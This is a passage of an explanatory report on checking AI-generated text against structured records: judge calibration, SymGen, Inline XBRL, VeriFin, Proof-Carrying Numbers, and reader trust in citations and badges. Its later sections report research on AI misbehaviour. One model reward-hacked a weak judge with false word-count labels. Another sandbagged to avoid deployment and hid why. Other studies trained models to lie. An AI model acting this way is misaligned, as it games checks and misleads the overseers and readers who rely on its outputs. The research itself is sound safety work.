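To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of claims that it has also graded. Even with 200 labelled claims (100 matches and 100 mismatches), Lee and colleagues' formula gives an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way for the 90%/70% judge at a pass rate of 70%. Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected estimate with one made directly from the same human labels, without a judge. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the direct estimate was more precise than the corrected one for all seven judges tested. On an easier set of comparisons, a corrected judge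 did better.

A corrected figure can be worse than the raw one when the judge is poor, because the formula's denominator is then small and magnifies every error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured denominators from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges grading exam answers in mathematics and biology. At 0.67, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 1.5 points in the corrected figure, and at 0.09 it becomes about 11. If the judge passes matches and mismatches equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no result.

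The judge must also behave the same way on the labelled claims as on the rest. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge had a denominator of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both can make the better model appear worse with high confidence. A developer who changes the audited model therefore needs new labels.

Noise can push the corrected rate outside the possible range. In the study of AI reviewers, a judge looked for pairs of similar review comments with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so it would label 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. An observed rate of 2% would give a corrected rate of −1.4%, which the researchers would report as zero.

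The formula also assumes that every claim is either a match or a mismatch, but judges make mistakes about missing evidence too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 claims that the system labelled "not enough information" although the benchmark's annotators had found evidence to settle them. The judge had the full evidence for 33 of these claims. It did not reach a verdict on 15 of them, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict that the system's validation rules overturned. In an audit, such mistakes would make coverage look lower than it is.

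### How much one judge's verdicts vary

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges choose between the answers in each pair ten times, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On the two benchmarks that used such pairs, the chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on roughly 87% of the pairs, but on the others two runs differed about 40% of the time.

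The totals were much steadier than the verdicts, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. No model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it in any rerun. An average over thousands of claims may therefore be fairly stable even when the table for one answer is not. If a judge had a 5% chance of changing each verdict, independently of the others, two audits of a 20-claim answer would agree on every row only 36% of the time.

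Choosing the better of two answers differs from comparing a claim with a record, so the rates may not carry over. However, Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical fact-checking requests sometimes received different verdicts. They suspect that the server's reuse of stored computations was partly responsible, but they did not isolate the cause.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. In an audit, claims on which the runs disagree are good candidates for human review. More runs don't help with consistent mistakes, though, and a judge that accepts confident closing messages as true may give the same wrong verdict every time.

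### Comparing answers that passed with answers that failed

None of these calculations shows whether passing the check predicts the accuracy of claims it does not cover. To find that out, reviewers need to draw random samples of answers that passed and answers that failed, check the prose of both without knowing which is which, and compare the error rates. Here are invented results for two checks.

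| | Passed answers with an error in the prose | Failed answers with an error in the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 18 of 200 (9%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Check B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |

A pass on check A is useful evidence about the prose, but a pass on check B is not, however accurately that check tests the structured output. If the two error rates are equal, right and wrong prose pass equally often, so a pass should not change a reader's opinion of the prose. Kaur makes the same point about attacks on models, where an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones cannot be used to distinguish them. With samples of this size, check B's true difference could be anything from about −5 to +7 percentage points, so the data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

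The reviewers should also count errors in the uncovered claims separately. A check that compares the prose with the record will make the groups differ on the claims it compares, and the total error counts can then differ even if the other claims show no difference. If the uncovered claims are wrong equally often in both groups, passing the check is evidence only about the 53 claims it covers.

The verdicts that Hu and colleagues studied and the citations that Jeong studied resemble check B, while the status fields of Advani's AppWorld agents resemble check A. But most of those agents' "success" entries were false, so a developer needs to know the error rate among the passed answers as well as the gap between the groups.

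The comparison works only if some outputs fail the check. When software forces every object to fit a schema, all answers pass the parsing check whether their prose is right or wrong, so a pass is no evidence that the prose is right. A system that retries until it passes and discards the failed attempts has a similar problem. Retrying can also change what a pass means, as when a translator responded to Lean's error messages by altering theorems until they compiled. The developer should repeat the comparison after any such change.

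### What an audit does and does not justify saying

The wordings below use the invented figures from this section.

| Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|
| "Of the 100 claims in this report, 54 match a checked entry, and we expect about 53 of those to be right." | "This report is 98% accurate." |
| "We have not checked the other 40 claims, which have no entry in the record." | "We found no errors in the other 40 claims." |
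| "Reviewers found no mismatches in 300 matched claims, each from a different answer chosen at random. We are 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%." | "Our answers never contradict the record." |
| "The judge passed 90% of matched claims. After correction for its measured errors, we estimate that 85% agree with the record." | "An independent AI confirmed 90% of the claims." |
| "We found errors in the prose of 9% of answers that passed and 30% of answers that failed." | "An answer that passes is safe to rely on." |
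| "Every record fits the schema." | "Every record has been verified." |

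## Tying displayed text to checked data, and what readers make of the marks

An audit starts after a model has written its text. Developers can also design the display to keep certain mismatches from reaching readers, either by copying values from the record into the text or by comparing the text with the record before showing it. These designs protect only some parts of the text. Many also mark the protected parts, so it matters what readers think the marks mean.

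### Copying values and quotations from the source

The oldest method is the template. A person writes "The {{branch}} branch had {{visits}} visits in {{month}}", and software replaces each name in braces with that field's value from the library's record, giving "The Elm Street branch had 4180 visits in 2027-02". If the record is right and the person chose the right fields, the sentence is right every time. But someone has to write every sentence in advance, and the text tends to sound as stiff as this example.

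In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) have a language model write the template instead. In their method, SymGen, the model receives JSON data and writes prose with references to fields in place of the values. Software then fills in the values. The model can also write small calculations, such as adding two quarters' scores to get a basketball team's points at half-time. Readers see ordinary text and can hover over a value to see which field it came from.

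The model can still choose the wrong field. If it wrote `visits_previous_month` in a sentence about February, the manager would read 3,800. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in 20 basketball summaries each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. They also tried adding references afterwards, by searching the finished text for each value in the data. Only 35–46% of those references were correct, probably because the same small numbers appear many times in a basketball table.

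SymGen protects the values but not the words around them. "The late opening has clearly paid off, with {{visits}} visits" would show the correct count, but the record does not support the claim that the late opening paid off.

The references also make the text somewhat less fluent when the data are complicated. GPT-4's basketball summaries scored 9.1 without references and 7.0 when it wrote the references directly, on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a human-written version. When it wrote plain prose first and then inserted the references, the summaries scored 8.3, but this took about twice as many tokens. On short biographies with simpler data, the versions with references scored higher than the plain ones. Depending on the model and the prompt, up to 4% of the texts contained the word "undefined" where a reference had failed. These are old models, and current ones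 would probably make fewer such errors.

Software can protect quotations in a similar way. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a writing tool in which a model asks students questions about their essays and can attach an excerpt to each question. The server checks that every excerpt appears in the essay, character for character, and silently drops any that doesn't, so the tool never highlights an invented quotation. The server does not check whether the question describes the student's argument fairly.

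Exact matching can pass misleading quotations and reject genuine ones. The airline's policy reads "We may offer a hotel room, subject to availability." An assistant could write that the airline will "offer a hotel room", and the quoted words would pass. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this but make quotations longer. A genuine quotation can also fail just because it has a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one. The server drops failures silently, so a developer should at least log them to see how many good excerpts are being lost.

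### One file for people and programs

Public companies in the United States used to file their accounts in two forms. One was a document for people, and the other was a data file in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit. The two could disagree. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, adopted rules that phased in Inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the document itself. In simplified form, a label on Apple's revenue for 2025 would look like this:

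```
<ix:nonFraction name="Revenues" contextRef="FY2025"
  unitRef="USD" scale="6">416,161</ix:nonFraction>
```

A browser shows 416,161 in a table headed "USD millions". A program reads the same digits, multiplies them by 10⁶ because of the `scale` setting, and records revenue of about $416 billion. There is only one copy of the digits, so changing them in the document also changes the data.

The labels can still be wrong. If someone set `scale` to 3, people would read $416 billion and programs would read $416 million from the same six digits. The labels also don't cover management's explanation of why revenue rose, which is often what investors most want to know. An AI system that answered in this format would have both problems, and the model itself would choose the labels.

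### Holding back claims that fail

Other systems let the model write freely and check its claims before anyone sees them. In *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for financial agents, a gate accepts a claim only if every required check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. A language model proposes how the claim maps onto the company's filing, but fixed rules determine which checks apply, so the model cannot skip one.

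Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, apply the same three outcomes to questions with a numerical answer. One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025. VeriFin sets the model's answer aside and works out what the figure should be:

1. It finds the components in the filing's XBRL data, with the right concept, period and unit. Here they are $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration.
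2. It looks for a formula in a source other than the model, such as the filing's own list of which items make up the total.
3. It calculates the total, $62,151 million.
4. A solver checks whether the model's answer is within half a unit of the last digit that the filing reports, which is half a million dollars in this case.

If VeriFin cannot find a component or a source for the formula, it abstains. Hall and colleagues tested it on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer they knew to be wrong. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, show the drawback of this approach.

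| GPT-5.5's answers | XBRLFiling (600 questions) | TAT-DQA (403) | FinanceBench (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 560 | 282 | 34 |
| Wrong but accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but rejected | 37 | 28 | 6 |
| No decision | 0 | 80 | 20 |

On FinanceBench, a user would have seen only about half of the answers. Across the six models, VeriFin reached a decision on 49–82% of those questions. It did much better on XBRLFiling, but Hall and colleagues built that set from the same relationships between items that VeriFin uses as formulas. VeriFin rejected some correct answers because it checked them against the wrong facts. In one case, it compared an answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. None of the 34 FinanceBench answers it accepted were wrong, but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are correct goes down to 89.7%.

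VeriFin checks one number at a time, whereas *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) checks whole texts. It splits a text into claims, searches for evidence for each, and passes the claim, flags it for review or blocks it, depending on the company's policy. For numbers, it compares value, unit and scale. In 840 runs by a team of financial agents, it found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims, which leaves three or four claims without support in an average run of about 27.

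Blocking three or four claims in every report would leave visible gaps. A sentence that begins "As a result" might lose the sentence before it, and a recommendation might lose its only caveat. Checking also takes time. On general-knowledge questions, where checking was most of the work, runs averaged 161 seconds, and only 69.6% of claims had support.

These are early results, with no comparison system and no human check of the verdicts. In the financial test, the evidence came from the agents' logs, which can include text the agents wrote themselves. A claim could therefore count as supported because another agent in the same team had made it earlier.

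### How Proof-Carrying Numbers work

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, takes a milder approach, in which every number appears but only those that pass a check get a mark. Solatorio works on data at the World Bank, and the method suits answers based on official statistics. Each fact in the database becomes a tuple, an ordered list of items:

⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

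Here v\* is the reference value, u is its unit, and m holds other details such as the version of the dataset. The main example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024:

⟨"clm_7ef6", GDP growth, PHL, 2024, 5.7, %, m⟩

When a user asks about Philippine growth, a retrieval tool gives this tuple to the model. The model writes its answer in ordinary prose but puts the number inside a tag with the tuple's identifier:

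```
The Philippine economy grew
<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2024.
```

A small program, the verifier, looks up the identifier and compares the displayed number v with v\*. The developer chooses which of four matching policies to allow, and a number passes if it satisfies any allowed policy.

| Policy | The displayed number v passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v\* | 5.7 passes, 5.69 fails |
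| Rounded to d decimals | v and v\* are equal after rounding both | With d = 1, 5.68 passes |
| Alias | v × s = v\* for a permitted scale s | "5 thousand" passes for 5,000 |
| Tolerance | v is within max(δ, ρ\|v\*\|) of v\*, and the tagged text has a word such as "about" | With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, "about 5.9" passes |

The right policy depends on the data. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal place for economic growth, and proposes that the organisations that publish data should also publish the policies.

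The display software then puts each number into one of three groups. A *verified* number has a tag and passes, so it gets a badge that shows the source when the reader hovers over it. A *flagged* number has a tag but fails, so it gets a warning. A *bare* number has no tag and gets no mark. The software determines the mark from the comparison alone, so the model can't choose it.

Solatorio proves several properties of the design:

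- Soundness: if the software marks a number as verified, some claim in the retrieved set matches it under the policy.
- Completeness: if a tag points to a real claim and the number matches, the software marks it as verified.
- Fail-closed behaviour: if a number has no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison, it stays unverified.
- Monotonicity: switching to a stricter policy can remove marks but never add them.
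- Resistance to spoofing: a model cannot earn a mark by writing a tick or the word "verified" in its answer.

The proofs are short because the verifier treats every number as unverified until it finds a match. Soundness therefore depends on how a match is defined, and the theorem doesn't fully support Solatorio's conclusion that "no fabricated value can be marked as Verified". Fail-closed behaviour keeps a made-up number without a tag from being marked as verified, but the number still appears on the screen. The last property protects the software, but readers may still mistake a tick typed by the model for the real badge, so the display should remove any such lookalikes.

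### Testing the rule on its own example

The verifier would also mark the number in this sentence:

```
Vietnam's economy grew
<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2023.
```

The identifier exists and both values are 5.7, so the number gets a badge even though the country and year are wrong. The tuple contains the correct country and year, but the matching rule does not use them. The rule would also accept "The Philippine economy shrank by 5.7%."

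To close this gap, the verifier would have to check that the indicator, entity, time, unit and direction of change all match the sentence. *FinGround* does part of this for financial answers, by extracting the value, unit, period and entity from each numerical claim and matching them against the cells of a table. But reading those details reliably from free prose takes a language model, or something like one, so the check would lose some of the certainty that makes PCN attractive. A developer who wants to keep that certainty can have the software write the whole phrase from the tuple, as in "GDP growth, Philippines, 2024: 5.7%", but this is a template again, and it sounds mechanical. A compromise is to print a short label after the number, as in "Vietnam's economy grew 5.7% [Philippines, 2024]". This is ugly, but a reader would notice the error without hovering over anything.

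The rounding policy has a different flaw. If the value in the data is 5.7 and the developer allows rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4 passes, as does any other number from 5.5 up to but not including 6.5, because they all round to 6. Solatorio's introduction gives a model that reports 6% instead of 5.7% as an example of the problem PCN should solve, but a later passage gives 6 as an example of a number that whole-number rounding accepts.

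The remedy is to round only the reference value, to the number of decimals in the displayed figure. A displayed 6 then passes because 5.7 rounds to 6, while 6.4 fails because 5.7 to one decimal is still 5.7. VeriFin's tolerance would also reject 6.4, but it would reject 6 as well because it depends on the precision of the source.

| Displayed number | PCN, rounding both to whole numbers | Rounding only the reference | VeriFin's tolerance (±0.05) |
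|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 6.0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 6.4 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The alias policy needs a similar fix. Under Solatorio's definition, a displayed 5 counts as a match for 5,000, because 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, whether or not the word "thousand" follows. The rule should require the scale word, just as the tolerance policy already requires a word such as "about".

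PCN can also be too strict. In Solatorio's own demonstration, the database returned growth of 5.69201612823412% and the model sensibly wrote 5.69, but the exact policy put a warning on the correct figure. A policy that allowed rounding to two decimals would have replaced the warning with a badge. The sentence would still have been wrong, because the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69% when the World Bank had already published the figure for 2024, and no matching policy checks that wording.

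Readers cannot see the tags, so PCN has almost no effect on fluency, but its coverage is limited. A number gets a badge only if the model tags it, and Solatorio does not measure how often models do. Numbers that the model calculates also have no tuple to match. In the library summary, PCN could verify the 4,180 visits but not the 10% increase, unless someone extended it to derived values, as Solatorio suggests for future work.

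The right design depends on how much the text must vary and how much harm a wrong number would do. A template is probably still the best choice for a refund notice, since it would have shown the Lisbon passenger a fare of $214 and a status of "requested". SymGen and PCN suit reports in which the figures come from a database but the wording changes each time. Withholding answers makes most sense when a wrong number would do more damage than a missing one, as in a company's accounts.

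### How often readers open the sources

SymGen and PCN both leave the final check to the reader, who can hover over a value to see where it came from. Few readers seem to do so. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems and recorded how they used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. The sample is very small, but these students had been told to assess accuracy, so everyday users may check even less.

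Larger studies of search engines suggest the same. Pew Research Center analysed browsing data that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, about 1% of visits led to a click on a source in the summary. (This is a share of visits, not of users as The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports.) In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

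Surveys give less consistent figures, partly because they count different groups. Two articles cite seemingly conflicting numbers from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts the chatbot figure at 42%, but as a share of people who use chatbots for news. Only 10% of respondents had used chatbots for news in the past week, according to the Reuters Institute podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The low figure therefore mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots, and it does not show that chatbot users click less than search users.

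The 42% is also self-reported. It is much higher than any rate researchers have observed, although people may take more care with news than with other topics.

### What citations do to trust

A citation that nobody opens can still affect the reader. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some participants the citations were relevant web pages, and for others they were random pages from other people's questions. (Even the relevant ones were unfaithful in the sense used earlier, because the software searched for them after the model had answered.)

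Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which puts random citations about 0.13 points above none. That gap could easily be chance, especially since the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not noticeably reduce trust below the level for answers without citations.

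That may be because participants rarely checked the citations. They hovered over a citation, which showed them its address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). They trusted those answers less than the others. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, though checking could equally have lowered trust. People who had hovered over a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less.

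Citations are a poor guide to quality for readers who rely on them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict how accurate it was. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources second most often, in 97.8% of responses, but ranked only fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%.

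Marks that express confidence can mislead in the same way. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, and some had a mark for high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence mark 0.15 points more accurate than answers with a low-confidence mark. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was about the same size. The mark affected right and wrong answers similarly, so high confidence made wrong answers seem more accurate too. All these effects were small, and participants could not open sources from a screenshot.

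Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who had very different ideas of what "confidence" meant. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If a vague label can give that impression, a badge with the word "verified" is even more likely to do so. Solatorio warns that users may take a badge on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer.

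More specific wording would help. Kekatos and colleagues argue that a fact-checking verdict should come with a separate statement of what the system guarantees and on what grounds. For PCN, a label such as "matches the World Bank's figure for the Philippines, 2024" could replace the tick. Readers could then see that the figure in the sentence about Vietnam is for the Philippines.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether basketball summaries agreed with a table of statistics. The researchers had planted errors in some summaries by pointing a reference at a different field with a similar value. With SymGen's links from the text to the table, people decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

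*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) had better results with a system that analyses records such as clicks on a website. In two online experiments, linking claims to the steps of the analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate than with no explanation. When the system also highlighted inconsistencies, wrong claims seemed less accurate. The highlighting probably explains the better results, because readers didn't have to make the comparison themselves, as they did with SymGen. Both experiments measured what people thought of the claims, not whether they made better decisions.

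### Whether marks change how unmarked text looks

In PCN, readers are supposed to be careful with numbers that have no badge. Solatorio leaves the question of whether they are for future work. Readers might instead take the badges as a sign that the whole paragraph was checked, or, because flagged numbers carry warnings, assume that anything without a warning is fine.

Psychologists call the last possibility the *implied truth effect*. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found signs of it. When some images had a label, people more often believed misleading claims that appeared with unlabelled, human-made images, perhaps because they took the missing label as a sign that the claim was sound. Although the labels concerned only where the images came from, they also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated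 images.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. PCN, which put a warning on the correct figure 5.69, would carry this risk if it did so often.

None of these experiments used badges for successful checks, so they do not show how readers would judge an unmarked number in PCN. Because PCN uses both badges and warnings, an unmarked number may seem less reliable when other numbers have badges, or more reliable when others have warnings.

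A developer can reduce the ambiguity by labelling all three groups, with "not checked" beside each bare number, but a paragraph full of labels is tiresome to read. A single line above the text is less intrusive, for example "We compared 4 of the 9 figures below with World Bank data, and none of the wording." The developer should then test the display by showing one group of readers a text with badges on some numbers and another group the same text without badges. Both versions would include the same false statement in an unmarked sentence. If the first group believes that statement more often, the badges are making readers more likely to trust unchecked text.

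## What happens when training rewards the checked output

The designs in the last section work on text that a model has already written. Training changes what the model writes, so a developer might use a check as a reward, hoping to improve the prose along with the records. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

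Suppose the grader for the library assistant looks only at the record:

reward(prose, record) = 1 if the record is correct, 0 if it is wrong

The prose has no effect on this reward. Two summaries with the same correct record get the same score, even if only one includes a claim that the late opening was a success. Training can still change the prose because it reinforces the whole answer, but whether accuracy improves depends on which prose happens to accompany the correct records. Say the model writes eight summaries, four of them with a correct record. If the prose is accurate in all four of those and in only one of the others, training will make accurate prose more common. If the prose is accurate in two summaries from each group, the reward favours neither accurate nor inaccurate prose. Once all eight records are correct, the scores are equal and training on these summaries teaches the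 model nothing more, even if the prose still contains errors.

Training can also weaken the link between good records and good prose if the model learns to improve the record alone. Search agents rewarded for correct answers did not clearly become more faithful in their citations, and Lean's error messages did more to make statements compile than to make them faithful.

### Word counts that fooled a weak judge

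Rewarding the checked part can also make the rest of the answer worse. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. One request was for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge that set the reward was a weaker model, bad at counting.

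During training, the model found that it could write the required number after a sentence, whatever the sentence's length. The chef's letter begins "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)", which is 11 words. The next two sentences have the labels 18 and 12, but they are 19 and 20 words long. (OpenAI published the example in translation, so the original lengths may have been different.)

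The model wrote the labels itself, and the judge often accepted them instead of counting. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, says that the judge caught about half of the violations at the start of training and fewer as training went on. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that the model's apparent accuracy rose in the judge's scores while its true accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended. The letter's reader is worse off than before, because the letter still breaks the rule and now also contains false statements about its own sentences.

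A short program could have counted the words correctly, but the researchers deliberately used a weak judge. The experiment is useful mainly as a model of tasks for which nobody can write such a program.

It is less clear whether this kind of training makes a model pursue its grader's approval in general. To test this, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents. These described what the grader favours and, for example, what users want or the law requires. Apollo and OpenAI then tracked which of these the model followed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect Apollo and OpenAI reported. The tendency may therefore depend on the model or the training.

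### Confessions

OpenAI also tried to make use of the separation. If a reward can improve one output without improving another, a developer can add an output and reward it only for honesty. OpenAI calls this output a *confession*.

After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a report on that answer. The report has a fixed structure:

- every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
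- for each of them, whether the answer met it and why
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

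In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had described the new sport as requested. It marked the word counts as "did not comply" and explained that it had labelled the sentences, but the first did not appear to have 12 words. The same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions in this experiment, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

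A model can fool a weak judge in its confession too, so this result needs an explanation. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The answer's reward therefore favours the hack. In the confession, a false denial may also fool the judge half the time. But if the model admits the hack, it can point to the line of code that games the test, and the judge only has to check that line. As long as the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false denial.

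The argument depends on admissions being easy to write and verify. That is plausible for a miscounted sentence or a rigged test. The argument is weaker when the model doesn't detect its own mistake, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions were of this kind.

### How much the confessions revealed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, none of which resembled its training tasks. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions, so the average alone doesn't give developers the figure they need, which is the share of violations that go unconfessed. If half of the answers broke instructions, the model hid or missed about 9% of the violations, but if only a tenth did, it hid or missed 44%.

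Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training mainly changed the confessions about bad answers, which more often listed the bad behaviour as a failed objective instead of expressing uncertainty. Confessions about good answers changed little, because the model rarely confessed to things it had not done even before this training.

A test of *sandbagging*, which is doing badly on purpose, had the opposite result. The model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't mention that it was trying to stay below the threshold. In a public discussion of the results, one of the OpenAI researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. The reason matters to an auditor because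 a deliberate wrong answer calls for a very different response from a mistake.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept that used little computation and data. The fixed structure also limits it, since Barak and colleagues point out that a model's confession may be honest about the questions in the form but not about "questions we did not know to ask for".

Even a perfect confession doesn't change the answer. The chef's letter still has sentences of the wrong length, and someone who receives only the letter sees the reassuring labels. To help that reader, the developer has to show the confession, withhold the letter or have the model try again. Lowering the answer's reward whenever the model confesses would bring back the incentive to hide mistakes, which the separate reward was meant to remove.

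### Whether the model became more honest

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether the training had made the model more honest. Marks suggested that such training might correct lies the model would otherwise have told, or might create a separate channel in which the model tells the truth even when it would lie elsewhere. The first requires a model that lies in its confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. OpenAI's analysis of the trained model's remaining errors found no deliberate omissions, and Wu then reported that there had been none in the untrained model either. Marks concluded that the training had probably made the confessions more thorough, and that this was useful but different from making the model more honest.

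Marks at first suspected that the model had merely learned the tendencies of the judge that graded its confessions. Boaz Barak and Wu replied that the tests used a different judge with a different question. The training judge rated the accuracy of the whole confession, while the test judge checked whether it admitted one particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deliberately wrong answers. Marks accepted this and withdrew the suggestion. Wu then volunteered a subtler possibility, that the training judge gave higher scores to longer confessions, which are more likely to contain something that sounds like an admission. In that case, confessions to things the model had not done should also become more common, and on some tests they did, slightly.

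Barak agreed that the tests were not designed to tempt the model to lie in its confessions, but he was still cautiously optimistic that a separate honest channel was possible. Wu cited the word-count experiment as a case where dishonesty arose by itself, and added that getting a model to try harder to find the truth is close to making it honest for most purposes.

Wu and Marks disagree about the likely result of an experiment that OpenAI had not run, in which the model would learn the word-count trick without any confession training. Wu expected its confessions to be much less accurate than those of the model that had confession training. Marks expected them to be no worse than at the start of training, and perhaps better, since learning a trick may also help a model recognise it. If Marks is right, the near-100% result is weaker evidence that confession training works than it seems.

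A small replication with Qwen3-8B, an open model, gives Marks's reading some support. Models that gave wrong confessions mostly stopped when the prompt made them number every word before reporting, which suggests they had been failing to count rather than covering up. After confession training, Qwen's honesty also held up when the instructions said that failed answers would count against it. But when the instructions told it to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its violations. The replication was easier than OpenAI's experiment in one respect, because a program set the confession reward by counting the words.

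A developer who is worried that a model might hide something serious has reason to care whether the confession improved through honesty or diligence, because a more diligent model could also lie more thoroughly if it had a reason to lie. The difference doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know whether a letter follows the rules.

### A block reserved for the truth

Marks's scepticism came partly from experiments at Anthropic, published in November 2025 as *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. The researchers gave models a tagged block marked "honest only" and trained them to tell the truth inside it. They wanted the models to treat the block as separate from the assistant's ordinary replies, so they also tried giving it a distinctive style. In another version, they trained the assistant to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions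 it had to answer truthfully in the block.

None of these attempts did better than training the assistant to be honest in ordinary conversation and adding the tags only when asking the question. The blocks repeated the assistant's lies, although the researchers had never rewarded a lie inside them. The general honesty training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five test settings. In three of those settings, the researchers had explicitly trained the models to lie, and the honesty training used unrelated material. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that adding certain prompts raised the rate further, to 65%.

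These percentages share a problem with much of the research on lying models. A model trained to say something false may come to believe it, which makes its statement an error rather than a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many such models did not meet the requirement that a liar believe its statement is false, which makes earlier results hard to interpret.

A 52% rate also leaves nearly half of the replies dishonest, so "honest only" at the top of a block would be a poor guarantee for a user.

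### Self-reports and the answers they describe

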